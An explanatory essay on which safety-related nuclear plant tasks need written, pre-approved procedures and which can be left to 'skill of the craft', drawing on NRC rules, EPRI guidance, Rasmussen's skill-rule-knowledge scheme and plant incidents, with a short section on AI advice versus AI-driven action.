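# When safety-critical work needs a written procedure, and how the rule could apply to AI

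## Procedures, approval and skill explained

In industries where a mistake can cause a major accident, such as nuclear power, oil refining, aviation and electricity supply, workers do some tasks from a written procedure and others from trained skill. A written procedure sets out how to do a task, and authorised people review and approve it before the task begins. Regulators and plant operators have had to decide which tasks need one when people do the work, and the same question arises when an AI system takes over part of it. The US nuclear rules are the most explicit on this, even for small maintenance jobs.

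### Replacing a gasket on a pump

Reactor equipment is safety-related if it must work to prevent an accident or limit the consequences of one. For example, a safety injection pump normally sits idle, but it has to force water into the reactor's cooling system if a pipe breaks. Work that can affect such equipment is also safety-related. This includes a mechanic's job of replacing a leaking gasket, the layer of softer material that seals the joint between the pump's casing and its cover.

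The mechanic first needs permission, because taking the pump out of service removes part of the plant's protection. The plant's licence limits how long the pump may be out of service. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) expects a plant to have a written method for obtaining permission and clearance and for logging the work, as set out in its guide to plant procedures, *Quality Assurance Program Requirements (Operation)* (1978).

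Operators next isolate the pump by closing the valves around it, cutting power to its motor, and locking and tagging each device so that nobody restores it by accident. The NRC's list of subjects for written procedures also includes locking and tagging. A mechanic's dexterity doesn't help here, because the danger depends on what people on other shifts know or assume about the pump.

Removing the cover is different. *Maintenance Work Package Planning Guidance for Fossil Power Plant Personnel* (2006), from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), is written for the planners who prepare maintenance jobs at coal, oil and gas plants. Under this guidance, planners may assume that a mechanic can use hand tools and read an assembly drawing. They should not assume that the mechanic knows how the component works inside or what doing the job badly could cause.

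Then the mechanic cleans the two faces of the joint and seats the new gasket. This is the part the regulator most clearly leaves to skill, since gasket replacement is the first of the NRC's three examples of work that may not need step-by-step instructions. But careful fitting can't make up for a gasket of the wrong material. The US Department of Energy (DOE), which oversees the country's nuclear weapons plants, collected cases of badly tightened joints in *Quality Assurance Related to Fastener Torque Requirements*. In one, most of the bolts on a machine shop's smaller ventilation ducts had worked loose, mainly because the designers had specified a gasket material too soft for the joint.

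EPRI counts tightening bolts as a basic skill at fossil-fuel plants, but the DOE is stricter about nuclear safety-related assemblies. It wants an explicit torque, meaning a stated turning force for the bolts, wherever the joint holds back a fluid. In another DOE case, a mechanic was instructed to tighten the nuts on a compressor's tie rods to 80 foot-pounds but didn't use a torque wrench. Two of the eight rods broke, and the torque on the others ranged from 175 to more than 250 foot-pounds. So the planner specifies the torque and relies on the mechanic's skill to apply it. The plant may also set a hold point, where work stops until a designated inspector allows it to continue.

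After reassembly, the plant tests the pump, and US rules call for a written test procedure with acceptance limits. The test can catch mistakes in work that nobody watched, but only if they cause a fault that shows up during the test. At the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, a mechanic put too much sealant on the bearing housing of an emergency feedwater pump in March 2000. According to the inspection report by the NRC (2001), the pump ran for a total of 10.5 hours before the bearing failed in May 2001, in the 88th minute of a 90-minute test. A one-hour test after the original work would probably not have revealed the problem.

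Finally, the operators return the pump to service. They remove the locks and tags, put every valve back in its standby position and record that the pump is available. This step also needs a written procedure, because one forgotten valve would leave the pump unable to deliver water, even with a perfect gasket.

Most of the writing in this job therefore covers its start and end, where the mechanic's work connects with other people's, and a few values in between that nobody can judge by feel.

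### Approval, qualification and level of detail

The job involves two kinds of consent that are easy to confuse. The operators give permission to work on this pump on this day. Pre-approval covers the method, with authorised people reviewing a procedure and releasing it before anyone acts on it. US rules require that review for documents governing quality-related work, and at one plant whose licence conditions appear in the same NRC file, a standing safety committee had to approve the procedures before anyone used them. The gasket job always needs the operators' permission, but usually nobody has pre-approved each movement of the mechanic's hands.

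The plant can accept that answer because the mechanic is qualified, which means that training and testing have shown that he or she can do the given task unsupervised. Workers are qualified task by task rather than by job title, so a mechanic qualified to change gaskets may not be qualified to rebuild the pump's seals. The nuclear industry uses the term "skill of the craft" for what a qualified worker can do reliably without written steps.

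The NRC expects all maintenance that can affect safety-related equipment, including gasket replacement, to follow written procedures, documented instructions or drawings "appropriate to the circumstances". Its allowance for skill applies only to the step-by-step detail. The decision to require a procedure is therefore separate from the decision about its level of detail, meaning how much it spells out rather than leaves to the worker. One line giving the part number and torque may be enough for a gasket. Repairing steam generator tubes, which the NRC names as a job needing its own procedure, will take many more lines.

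According to EPRI, the more a planner relies on the worker's skill, the less the planner has to write. Its guidance for fossil-fuel plants sets three levels of instruction. A complex, rarely performed job with no existing procedure gets detailed instructions. If a sufficient procedure already exists, a simple work package can refer to it. Routine minor work with no risk of tripping the generator and very little risk to people gets no instructions.

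Calvert Cliffs shows how hard it can be to tell whether a fault lies in a procedure's level of detail or in the worker. The joint there uses sealant instead of a gasket. One step in the mechanic's written maintenance order referred to pages of the manufacturer's manual that limited the sealant to a thin film, and NRC inspectors noted that the manual also set a maximum thickness of 0.015 inches. The plant's investigators concluded that the mechanic had kept to that limit and that it was too generous, so they revised the manual. The NRC inspectors disagreed. Photographs showed sealant running down the walls of the oil sump, and a manufacturer's representative who watched the same mechanic work on a sister pump a month later had said he was using too much. The NRC's *EA-01-206* (2001) therefore recorded the formal violation as a failure to follow instructions.

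The inspectors have the stronger argument, at least on the physical evidence. But they also faulted the maintenance order because it lacked acceptance criteria for critical bearing clearances. The mechanic and his colleagues had received training on excess sealant in 1998. A plant can therefore have a procedure, and a worker trained on the exact point at issue, and still have the detail in the wrong places.

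### Rasmussen's three kinds of performance

The word "skill" has a narrower meaning in psychology, and the two meanings are often confused. The psychological meaning comes from *Skills, Rules, and Knowledge*, a 1983 paper by Jens Rasmussen of Denmark's Risø National Laboratory. Rasmussen had designed a reactor control room and studied how technicians find faults in electronic circuits, according to Surfing Complexity's *From Rasmussen to Moylan* (2026). He sorted human performance by what controls the action.

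In skill-based performance, the body follows a smooth, practised pattern without conscious control. His example is riding a bicycle. Riders cannot say how they keep their balance, and they use conscious thought only for general adjustments, such as taking more care on a slippery road. The mechanic's feel for a nut starting cleanly on its thread is also skill-based.

In rule-based performance, a person follows a stored rule or procedure in a familiar situation. The rule may come from experience, a colleague or something like a recipe, and the person can usually state it. For example, a mechanic may tighten the bolts of a cover in a crosswise order so that the gasket compresses evenly.

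Knowledge-based performance begins when no known rule fits the situation. The person has to set an explicit goal, picture how the system works inside, and test plans against that picture before acting. If the new gasket leaks as badly as the old one, the mechanic has to work out the cause, which might be a warped cover or a cracked casing.

Rasmussen illustrates all three with one flowmeter. An operator holding a flow at its target watches the needle and corrects continuously, by practised feel. On another occasion, the same needle shows flow when the valve is shut, and the operator takes this as a cue for a known response, which is to recalibrate the meter. If the odd reading persists after recalibration, the operator has no stock response left and has to think about the pipework, and may suspect a leak.

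People find it difficult to switch to this last kind of thinking, and they put it off. Rasmussen quotes operators who were on duty during the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island reactor in Pennsylvania. One told Congress that he had interpreted a gauge through the emergency procedure, which its writers had based on the accidents they expected. Another said the crew kept trying to work out which procedure applied, when nobody had written one for what was happening.

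Nuclear regulation uses "skill" much more broadly than Rasmussen does. The NRC's examples of work that may be done without detailed steps include troubleshooting electrical circuits. Almost none of that work is skill-based in Rasmussen's sense. Some of it is rule-based, and the harder part is knowledge-based, because the technician has to reason about how a broken circuit behaves. The regulator's test is whether a qualified person can do the task properly without written steps, regardless of the kind of thinking involved. Rasmussen's categories would also make a poor legal boundary. He wrote that the border between skill-based and rule-based performance is not distinct and shifts with a person's training and attention, so the same task can fall on either side of it within a day.

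His scheme does, however, explain some limits of procedures. A procedure can supply rules but not the practised skill needed to carry out each step, and it gives little help in situations its writers did not foresee.

### Two ways to draw the line badly

A plant's written procedures can omit a dangerous task, or the dangerous part of a task. This happened with the gasket job at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. In October 1996 staff there found that no cooling water was flowing through one of the two heat exchangers that cool the motor of a safety injection pump. The NRC's *Information Notice No. 97-52* (1997) reports that somebody had fitted a solid gasket where one with holes belonged, which blocked the water. An end chamber in the other heat exchanger was half a turn out of position, which cut the cooling surface by two-thirds. The pump might have had to run for about 24 hours after a medium-sized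 pipe break, but the plant's engineers calculated that its motor bearings could have failed within the first two.

The mechanics had a checklist, but it was generic and did not cover which way round the gaskets and chambers go or why that mattered. The NRC gave two causes: inadequate written guidance and insufficient knowledge of how the cooler fits together. Either one alone might have been harmless. A worker who understood the cooler, for example, could have managed with the checklist. The plant responded by writing a procedure for taking apart and reassembling the coolers, with instructions to mark matching parts beforehand and to measure the water flow through each cooler.

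The opposite error is to write down so much that workers stop reading. EPRI's *Applying Skill of the Craft to Maintenance Planning* (2014) uses the term "work package bloat" for repeating basic site rules and management expectations in the instructions for a particular job, typically to make up for workers who have not been complying with them. EPRI objects that the practice hides deficiencies elsewhere, undercuts the training programme and raises the risk of human error. It does not claim that workers stop reading, but bloat can easily lead to that. A mechanic who has to get through a page on the use of hand tools will learn to skim, and may then miss the line about the solid gasket on the next page.

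The balance is hard to keep because a missing procedure is easier to notice than an excess of them. An omission like Vogtle's leads to a disabled pump, an investigation and a new procedure. Excess builds up through such responses, each of them reasonable, and no single added page causes an event that an inspector could trace back to it.

### Advice and action by an AI system

When an AI system is used in this kind of work, much depends on whether it advises or acts. A system that monitors the pump's temperatures and recommends opening the motor cooler is giving advice. A qualified person can weigh that advice, refuse it, or ask for permission to do the job in the ordinary way. The same holds if the system drafts the steps for the mechanic, provided that authorised people actually review the draft before anyone uses it, because the AI's output then has to pass pre-approval before it can affect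 the pump.

An AI-driven action is a change to equipment or a process that the AI system itself selects or carries out, such as closing the isolation valve or starting the pump for its test. Closing the valve counts even if an ordinary motor turns it, provided the AI's choice goes to the motor without a person deciding on it. Some cases are hard to classify as either AI-driven action or advice, especially when an operator has a few seconds to confirm a recommendation and no independent way to check it. Formally, the operator has received advice, but if the operator routinely confirms every recommendation, the AI is in practice selecting the action, and the operator's qualification does very little to protect the pump.

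## Which nuclear activities must have a written procedure

The US rule on written procedures at nuclear plants is Criterion V of Appendix B, a set of quality assurance requirements in Part 50 of the federal nuclear regulations. The Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, issued Appendix B in 1970 after incidents and near-misses had shown the need for formal checks on design and construction, according to the NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a 2026 proposal to revise much of Part 50. Criterion V is two sentences long and doesn't specify which tasks need a procedure. A 1978 regulatory guide lists those tasks, and the conditions of a plant's licence make the list binding.

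### What Criterion V requires

The rule applies to "activities affecting quality", which in Appendix B means only work that affects the safety-related functions of equipment. The work doesn't have to take place at the equipment, and Appendix B also has criteria for purchasing, storage and shipping.

The phrase "activities affecting quality" does have limits. The NRC's *TS/RG 1.33 v. Appendix B, Criterion V*, a set of training slides for inspectors, includes a sample violation in which a plant found a relay's setting outside its tolerance but failed to write the internal report its procedure required. The sample cites Criterion V, but the trainers thought this a weak choice because the activity affecting quality was arguably the relay test, and the plant's mistake came in the paperwork afterwards.

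Criterion V requires the activities it covers to have "documented instructions, procedures, or drawings, of a type appropriate to the circumstances". It doesn't define "appropriate", so the same rule can cover both work on a gasket and a refuelling. The plant chooses the kind of document and its level of detail. A drawing may be enough for routing a cable, whereas starting a reactor takes a long procedure with check-off lists. But after a failure, an inspector can decide that the document wasn't detailed enough, as happened with the checklist at Vogtle.

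People must then follow the document when they do the work. A plant can therefore break the rule either by having no suitable document or by not following the one it has. People must follow the document even where it is stricter than it needs to be. In one case from the NRC's *Examples of Minor Issues* (2023), a plant's procedure for repairing foam seals required half an inch of foam to protrude. The repaired seals had three-eighths of an inch, and the foam's manufacturer allowed as little as a quarter. The NRC counts this as a minor failure to follow the procedure. Including an unnecessary number in a procedure gives people another way to violate it, which is a good reason to leave the number out.

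Criterion V also requires the documents to contain acceptance criteria, either numbers or descriptions, so that people can tell whether important work has succeeded. For a charging pump in the same NRC guidance, the acceptance limit on vibration was 0.325 inches per second. The plant had added a tighter limit of 0.320, and if vibration exceeded it, the plant had to test the pump every nine months instead of every eighteen.

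Criterion II of Appendix B adds that control over these activities should match the equipment's importance to safety. This is the oldest nuclear form of the graded approach. It governs how much control a plant applies, but every activity affecting quality still needs a document. Criterion II gives no scale for matching control to importance, so the cautious choice for a plant is to control everything tightly. Commenters have complained to the NRC that Appendix B is prescriptive and doesn't help plants adapt their programmes to low-risk activities. They have a point about the missing method, although the text does state the principle.

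### The list in Regulatory Guide 1.33

A regulatory guide describes a method that NRC staff will accept for meeting a regulation. An appendix to Regulatory Guide 1.33, the source of the gasket example, lists ten categories of typical safety-related activities that should have written procedures.

| Category | Examples from the list |
|---|---|
| 1. Administration | Locking and tagging, shift turnover, bypassing a safety function |
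| 2. General plant operation | Going from cold shutdown to hot standby, refuelling |
| 3. Safety-related systems in pressurised water reactors | Starting, venting or draining the emergency core cooling system |
| 4. Safety-related systems in boiling water reactors | The same actions on that design's systems |
| 5. Abnormal conditions and alarms | One procedure for each safety-related alarm |
| 6. Emergencies | Loss of coolant, loss of electrical power, fire, earthquake |
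| 7. Control of radioactivity | Discharging liquid waste, entering radiation areas |
| 8. Test equipment and surveillance tests | Calibrating gauges, measuring leakage from the containment |
| 9. Maintenance | Repairing steam generator tubes, replacing safety valves |
| 10. Chemistry | Sampling the water and keeping it within limits |

The NRC is much more specific about some categories than others. It wants a separate procedure for each safety-related alarm, normally giving the alarm's meaning, the source of the signal, what happens automatically, and what the operator should do immediately and later. It also wants a procedure for every surveillance test that the licence requires. These tests regularly check that standby equipment still works. For maintenance, it provides a general sentence, some named repairs, and an allowance for the skills of qualified people, which the next section examines.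 One likely reason is that operators act on a running plant, while mechanics usually work on equipment that operators have isolated and will test before using it again.

According to the guide, a plant should prepare repair procedures before the work begins. For major equipment that it expects to repair, it should preferably do so early in the plant's life. A crew facing a leaking steam generator then doesn't have to invent the repair method during an outage.

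The NRC states twice in the guide that the list is incomplete. It intended the list as a minimum and expected many other activities to need procedures too. Plants differ in layout, so some entries won't apply, and a plant may combine, split or delete entries to suit its own set of procedures. If the list were complete, a plant could easily defend a missing procedure by saying the task was not on it. Because the list is open, the general test in Criterion V still applies to unlisted tasks. The open wording has also helped keep the list usable even though it is old enough to mention chart recorders and have no entry for software.

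### How a licence makes the list binding

Ignoring a regulatory guide does not generally break the law, and failing to follow one of a plant's own procedures is not automatically a violation. According to the NRC training slides, either failure can become a violation if the guide or procedure is connected to a statute, regulation, NRC order or licence condition.

The guide's list usually applies to a plant through its technical specifications, the operating limits and administrative rules that form part of its licence. In the NRC's standard version, specification 5.4.1 requires the plant to establish, implement and maintain written procedures for the activities on the list. It also requires emergency operating procedures and procedures for fire protection, quality assurance for environmental monitoring, and several other programmes. The specification cites a particular revision of the guide,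 dated February 1978, so a plant with this wording stays tied to the 1978 list until its licence changes, even if the NRC revises the guide.

Some licences have their own wording. The specifications that the NRC filed with the guide require the station with the standing safety committee to have detailed procedures for eight kinds of activity, including refuelling and any maintenance that would affect the reactor's safety.

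Under the NRC's *Interpretation*, "implement" means that people must carry out the actions the procedure prescribes. They do not have to hold a copy and sign off each step unless something else requires it. At Humboldt Bay in California, the specification on radiation protection only required the plant to "maintain" its procedures, but the NRC's regional office took that to include following them. A plant is therefore unlikely to be excused for not following a procedure because its specification was loosely worded.

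In one case that led to a finding under specification 5.4.1, a plant lost two of the three pumps that circulate cooling water through its condenser, where steam from the turbine turns back into water. The plant had a procedure for this, but the control room operators didn't carry it out, which contributed to a loss of vacuum in the condenser. The operators then had to cool the reactor by other means, including its safety relief valves. A similar event had happened over a month earlier, but nobody had used it to improve the procedures. The NRC rated the finding as having very low safety significance because all the equipment for limiting an accident remained available.

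### Choosing a citation and judging its weight

Many failures violate both Criterion V and specification 5.4.1, so inspectors have to choose which to cite. The NRC's trainers told a seminar that inspectors should generally cite the technical specification if it is more specific. Criterion V may be the better choice where the failure clearly affected safety-related equipment, as with a maintenance procedure, and where the plant needs to correct more than the single error.

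The trainers also advised inspectors to consider which citation is easier to defend. That may be the technical specification, because its wording is broader and the guide names particular activities. Citing the specification is most useful when the plant has not marked the procedure as quality-related. One provision covers work by its effect on equipment and the other by its subject, so a task falls outside both only if it can't affect a safety function and no entry on the list covers it.

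Inspectors then judge how much the violation matters. The plant must correct a minor violation, but the NRC normally leaves it out of the inspection report and takes no enforcement action. The NRC rates more serious findings by colour, starting with green for very low safety significance.

The NRC uses paired examples to show the difference between minor and more-than-minor violations. In one pair, a procedure required a plant to keep heating cables on in its diesel fire pump room from the end of September to the end of April, but an inspector found them off in December. The violation is minor if the room stayed above 50 degrees Fahrenheit, the minimum for operation. In the minor example, a steam boiler was keeping it at 68. The violation is more than minor if the room fell below 50 for long enough to reduce the equipment's ability to work. In another pair, operators skip a page of a pump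 test. This is minor if the pump later passes the whole test, and more than minor if the later test shows the pump could not have done its job.

A violation can count as more than minor even if no equipment fails. Errors in an engineer's calculation, for example, are enough if they raise reasonable doubt about whether the equipment would survive an earthquake. The workers in each pair did the same thing, and the outcome depended on spare margin or luck. Judging violations by outcome is a fair way to allocate inspectors' time, but it is much less useful for deciding which tasks need a procedure, because the operators who skipped the page did not know whether the pump would pass.

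### A falling stator, a slow valve and a hole in the floor

Three cases test which activities the rule covers. In the first, on 31 March 2013, a plant was moving the 525-ton stator of its main generator (the stationary part in which the current forms) when the temporary overhead crane collapsed. The stator fell and extensively damaged parts of the plant, affecting safety-related equipment.

The generator makes electricity and does not protect the reactor. The NRC still treated the lift as an activity affecting quality, which makes sense only if the test covers anything the load might hit. The plant's procedures required detailed drawings, specifications, evaluations or certifications to support any temporary hoist, and a load test in every configuration the crew would use. According to the NRC, the plant approved a hoist design without that documentation, missed deficiencies in the supplier's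 load calculation and did not carry out the full load tests.

The trainers wrote up the case under both provisions, with nearly the same facts in each version. Under specification 5.4.1, the NRC relies on the guide's sentence about maintenance that can affect safety-related equipment. The violation was a failure to follow a procedure. Longer instructions for the crane crew would probably not have helped, because the trouble began before the lift, when the plant accepted a hoist that nobody had properly tested.

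In the second case, a plant's maintenance staff adjusted a valve for which there was no procedural guidance. The valve, SW-4B, can shut off the turbine building's branch of the service water system, which carries heat away from other equipment. On 5 October 2005 it failed a routine test of how long it takes to open or close (its stroke time), and the plant had to enter a licence condition that limits operation with equipment out of service. The NRC cited Criterion V, rated the finding green, and recorded that the plant had strengthened its guidance on adjusting safety-related components.

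In its short account, the NRC doesn't explain why adjusting this valve took more than ordinary mechanical skill. The best explanation is that the valve had to complete its stroke within a set time, and a mechanic who wasn't given that time could leave it moving smoothly but too slowly. The test exposed the problem, but if the valve had happened to pass, the missing guidance might have gone unnoticed for years.

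The third case comes from the DOE, whose nuclear sites have their own quality assurance rule. EFCOG, a group of DOE contractors, describes it in its *Regulatory Summary for 10 CFR 830.122 (QA Rule)*, a guide for staff who screen events for violations. Workers were installing sumps to catch spilled fluids, an environmental job in an area the site didn't consider part of the nuclear facility. They had no procedure or work instruction. Somebody told them roughly where to cut the concrete floor and to connect the sumps to a convenient power source. Nobody had reviewed what lay beneath the floor, although the area held switchgear, cables and a power feed for the safety features of a nearby nuclear facility.

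The DOE counted the work as a nuclear safety matter because poor instructions and reviews could have led to an unauthorised interruption of a safety system's power supply, though the account doesn't mention a severed cable. Its rule covers activities that affect, or may affect, the safety of a nuclear facility, and contractors call this link a "nuclear nexus". EFCOG extends the idea to an ordinary standby generator that failed because somebody had entered the wrong maintenance date in a database. Although no safety system had yet failed, the error had a nuclear nexus because staff scheduled maintenance on safety systems through the same process.

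A link that broad could cover all the work on a site, which is why the DOE pairs it with a graded approach. For the sump job, a drawing of the floor, a check for buried cables and a named power source would have dealt with most of the danger without a manual. The harder problem is that the workers couldn't have known from the task itself that it needed these precautions, because cutting concrete is harmless in most places. A site therefore can't sort tasks reliably by name, and somebody has to check the location before deciding that a job is routine.

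### The 2026 proposal for an alternative

The NRC (2026) announced a large package of changes to its reactor rules on 1 July 2026, including Appendix T, which some applicants could choose instead of Appendix B. Critics had told the NRC that Appendix B had not changed in substance since 1970, did not explicitly address digital systems, and was unfamiliar to many suppliers outside the nuclear industry. The NRC based Appendix T on ISO 19443, an international quality standard for nuclear suppliers.

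As drafted, this option would be open only to applicants for new construction permits or operating licences, not to plants that already have an operating licence. The new plant would have to be "nth-of-a-kind", meaning that it repeats a design somebody has already built and operated. It could not depart from the first plant in ways that change the design, classification, manufacture or operation of the equipment that Appendix T covers. The applicant would also have to submit its procedures and work processes with the application.

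Two of the draft's criteria deal with procedures. Criterion 4 would require the plant to prepare, review, approve, issue, use and revise documents that prescribe processes. Its wording is almost identical to the DOE requirement that EFCOG reproduces in its guide. Criterion 5 would require people to do the work "using approved instructions, procedures, or other appropriate means".

The last four words matter most because they would allow something other than a document. Under Criterion V, every activity affecting quality needs a document, and only its type can vary. The NRC's explanation of its draft Criterion 5 covers inspections, hold points and audits but doesn't define "other appropriate means". A plant might argue that training alone is enough for some tasks. A stricter reader would answer that "approved" also applies to the other means, so they would still need approval in advance. The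 final rule ought to settle this, because the two readings lead to different answers for the valve adjustment.

The draft would require a graded approach, and it lists factors to weigh, including the equipment's importance to safety, the size of the hazard and the stage of the plant's life. The applicant would have to document the basis for grading each requirement and send it to the NRC in advance. Grading could not remove any other requirement that applies, so a new plant whose licence contained standard specification 5.4.1 would probably still need procedures for everything on the 1978 list.

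The NRC's independent advisers, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, reviewed the package in July. In *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), the committee concluded that Appendix T was an adequate substitute for Appendix B at repeat plants. It suggested that the NRC reconsider barring first-of-a-kind plants from using Appendix T, since suppliers might otherwise have to run two quality programmes for the same design.

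The committee also found that the draft is inconsistent about equipment that is not safety-related but still matters to safety, for instance as a backup layer of protection. The software requirement covers only the conditions that designers plan for in a plant's design basis, and the committee pointed out that this would leave out the digital controls of such equipment. More generally, it warned that removing prescriptive requirements could introduce new weaknesses and that the speed of the work could leave contradictions in the text. None of its comments on quality assurance deals with "other appropriate means".

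Eleven state attorneys general (2026), including those of Illinois and California, told the NRC in August that the scale and speed of its changes were deeply concerning. NRC chairman Ho Nieh had said in July that he wanted the commissioners to review a final rule around the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*.

By early December 2026, the NRC had completed other rules under the same presidential order. One lets applicants reuse data from DOE and military reactor projects, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*. Another changes how the agency runs contested hearings, according to the National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026). Appendix T was still a proposal, and Criterion V remained in force.

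## What counts as skill that needs no written steps

The NRC's allowance for skill is one sentence in item 9(a) of the 1978 list. Skills "normally possessed by qualified maintenance personnel" may not need detailed step-by-step instructions. The NRC gives three examples: replacing gaskets, troubleshooting electrical circuits, and changing the gears or slide wires of chart recorders. (A slide wire is a resistance wire that the recorder uses to track the position of its pen.)

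The word "normally" limits the exception to skills common in the trade, so a plant can't invoke it because one mechanic is unusually talented. The word "may" leaves the plant to judge each job. The NRC doesn't define skill or give a test for it, and it presents the three jobs as examples.

### What the three examples share

Each example concerns a single device, and people do the same work in many kinds of plant. Poor work also tends to show soon. A badly seated gasket leaks when operators restore the pressure, a recorder with the wrong gear runs its paper at the wrong speed, and a circuit with an unrepaired fault still doesn't work.

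In deciding which jobs need written steps, the NRC seems to have cared more about the equipment than about how hard the handwork is. Tracing an electrical fault and replacing a gasket are among its examples of work that doesn't need them. Changing a filter is easier than tracing a fault, yet the NRC lists replacing important strainers and filters among the repairs that need a procedure prepared in advance. It also lists replacing the seals of recirculation pumps, although a seal does much the same thing as a gasket. The NRC describes these as repairs to major equipment.

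Troubleshooting fits a written procedure least well, because nobody can write all its steps in advance. Suppose a fault lies in one of 16 sections of a circuit. A technician can find it in four measurements by testing at the midpoint, working out which half contains the fault, and repeating the process on that half. A script covering every possible result would need 15 branch points, and would work only for that circuit and only if it had a single, steady fault. Real faults can come and go, or occur in pairs.

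A plant could write steps for replacing a gasket, but they would add little. Troubleshooting often can't be reduced to written steps, so the plant has to rely on the technician's reasoning whether or not it is reliable. This is a weaker reason for going without a procedure, and the plant should therefore limit what the technician may do while troubleshooting.

The NRC's list does contain such limits. It includes written procedures for bypassing safety functions, for controlling jumpers (temporary wires that connect two points of a circuit), and for disconnecting and reconnecting the wiring that passes through the reactor vessel's head. A technician can therefore choose what to measure next without a script, but needs a written method before changing certain circuits. A useful troubleshooting instruction would state which circuits the technician may touch, what they may disconnect, when to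 stop and ask, and which test will show that the repair worked.

### Competing definitions

Plants have filled the gap in the NRC's wording in different ways. EPRI's 2014 report on skill of the craft quotes three definitions from the industry:

- Skills of a particular trade that workers can perform properly without written instructions, as listed in the training department's analysis of tasks.
- The skills, knowledge and abilities a person needs to qualify for work in areas of low hazard or below.
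- A separate description for each trade, covering the proficiency it requires and the kinds of work its members can do safely without enhanced planning.

EPRI considers the intent of all three the same, but they would give different answers for a pipefitter remaking a bolted joint on a safety injection pump. A plant using the training department's list would look up the task. A plant using the hazard of the area might have to require written steps, however simple the joint. At a plant with a description for each trade, the answer would depend on what the plant had written about pipefitters.

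EPRI's definition covers skills that qualified workers can perform "consistently error free", without written instructions and "independent of the risk to human performance". The last phrase is obscure, but it probably means that workers can still perform the skill without error in conditions that make mistakes more likely, such as time pressure. If "error free" is taken literally, no skill qualifies, because everyone makes mistakes. A more workable reading is that errors are already so rare that written steps would not reduce them further. To apply that reading, a plant would have to compare error rates with and without instructions, which it can't determine from a job title.

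### Sorting by difficulty, importance and frequency

To determine which skills workers can be assumed to have, EPRI starts with how plants design their training. Training staff rate each task by difficulty, importance and frequency, then decide whether it requires no training, training, or training with periodic retraining. A difficult, important and rare task is the natural candidate for retraining, since people forget it between occasions.

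Skill of the craft is the basic ability that workers already have when the plant hires them. Training staff have left it out of the programme because it is fundamental to the trade. EPRI concludes that tasks that require training are not skill of the craft. Those tasks go into a qualification matrix, which supervisors use to assign work.

EPRI's category is much narrower than the NRC's exception. Troubleshooting a safety-related circuit would be on the NRC's list of examples, but it almost certainly requires training, so it would be outside EPRI's category. Gasket replacement could be inside or outside EPRI's category, depending on whether the plant teaches it.

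Under the narrow definition, trained tasks fall outside skill of the craft. Planners can still leave detail out of the instructions for these tasks because EPRI lists the worker's qualifications as a separate reason for doing so. A planner who overlooked this might conclude that trained tasks need more writing than untrained ones. That would add to the work package bloat EPRI wants to reduce by keeping "lesson plan" detail out of instructions, partly because the training programme already covers it.

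### Five factors and a dispute about frequent tasks

EPRI suggests that planners judge each step of a task by five factors: its complexity, how often people perform it, its consistency, the risk and consequence of error, and the workers' qualifications. Judging steps separately is sensible because one job can include very different steps, as the gasket job does.

EPRI calls this method deterministic but gives no weights or scores, so two careful planners could still disagree. It does make clear that a task requiring no training may still need extra detail or controls if it is complex or if a mistake would have serious consequences. Planners should make these exceptions with advice from supervisors who know the trade.

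Frequency is the most debatable factor. Maintenance planners usually treat a frequent task as needing fewer written steps, since workers remember it. In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the legal scholar Louis Kaplow reached what looks like the opposite conclusion about law. A rule, such as a speed limit of 55 miles per hour, fixes in advance what people must do. A standard, such as a ban on driving at an excessive speed, leaves drivers and courts to work that out in each case. Writing a good rule takes more work at the start, but that work is done only once, whereas people have to interpret a standard every time they apply it. Rules are therefore better suited to similar situations that come up often.

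Suppose writing and approving a procedure takes 40 hours, and working out the method from the manufacturer's manual takes two hours per job. By Kaplow's reasoning, the procedure will have saved those 40 hours after 20 jobs. The planner replies that a mechanic already knows the method by the twentieth job and doesn't have to work it out again.

Both arguments are sound, but they concern different things. Kaplow's argument supports settling the method for a frequent task in advance, which a plant can do through training as well as through a document. The planner's argument is against making an experienced worker read the method each time. Relying on memory alone is still a problem, because two mechanics can remember different methods, and practice can reinforce a bad habit as firmly as a good one.

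The arguments all support full written steps most strongly for tasks that are rare for each worker but common across the industry, such as overhauling a type of turbine that many plants own. The worker is likely to have forgotten the details, and one well-written procedure can serve hundreds of jobs.

### How plants check that a worker has the skill

Workers usually earn a qualification by passing a task performance evaluation. A qualified evaluator watches the worker do the task, in the workplace or a simulated one, and judges whether the work is competent. EPRI keeps this evaluation separate from on-the-job training.

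EPRI also coordinates standardized task evaluations, which combine a written test with a performance test on one specific task. A contractor who passes at one plant can show the result at the next. EPRI holds contractors to the same standard as permanent staff, and it tells planners not to write different instructions for the two groups.

These checks usually miss the tasks to which the skill exception applies most directly. Plants routinely evaluate workers on the tasks on the qualification list, but tasks that need no training are usually not on it. For those tasks, the main evidence of skill is that the plant hired the person into the trade. EPRI says a supervisor who doubts a worker's ability can order an evaluation, but this helps only if the supervisor already has a reason for doubt.

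When a plant discovers that workers don't know something their training should have covered, EPRI allows planners to add detail to the instructions until the training department and supervisors fix the problem. Someone then has to remove the extra detail, or it will clutter the instructions permanently.

### Four premises behind the exception

Neither the NRC nor EPRI sets out the case for the exception as a formal argument, but it appears to rest on four premises:

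1. The skill is common to the trade.
2. Someone has tested that this worker has it.
3. People notice errors in time to correct them.
4. Any errors they miss are tolerable.

If all four hold, detailed steps add little and may distract the worker. Each can fail separately.

A skill can be common to a trade but still require local knowledge to use safely. Any mechanic can fit a gasket, but the mechanics at Vogtle also had to know that this cooler needed a gasket with holes. "Normally possessed" describes the average worker and the average joint, and safety-related equipment often differs from the average in ways that aren't visible from outside.

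Testing has the gap described above, and even a formal qualification records only what a person did on one day with an evaluator watching. It can show that a worker is able to do the task, but it is much weaker evidence of what the worker will do on a familiar job a year later.

Whether people notice their errors also determines whether they improve with experience. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist known for his work on errors of judgement, and Gary Klein, who studied experts such as fire commanders, agreed that people can trust an expert's intuition under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough for the available cues to indicate what will happen next, and the expert must have had a chance to learn those regularities through long practice with quick, clear feedback. An expert's confidence is not a reliable sign that either condition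 holds.

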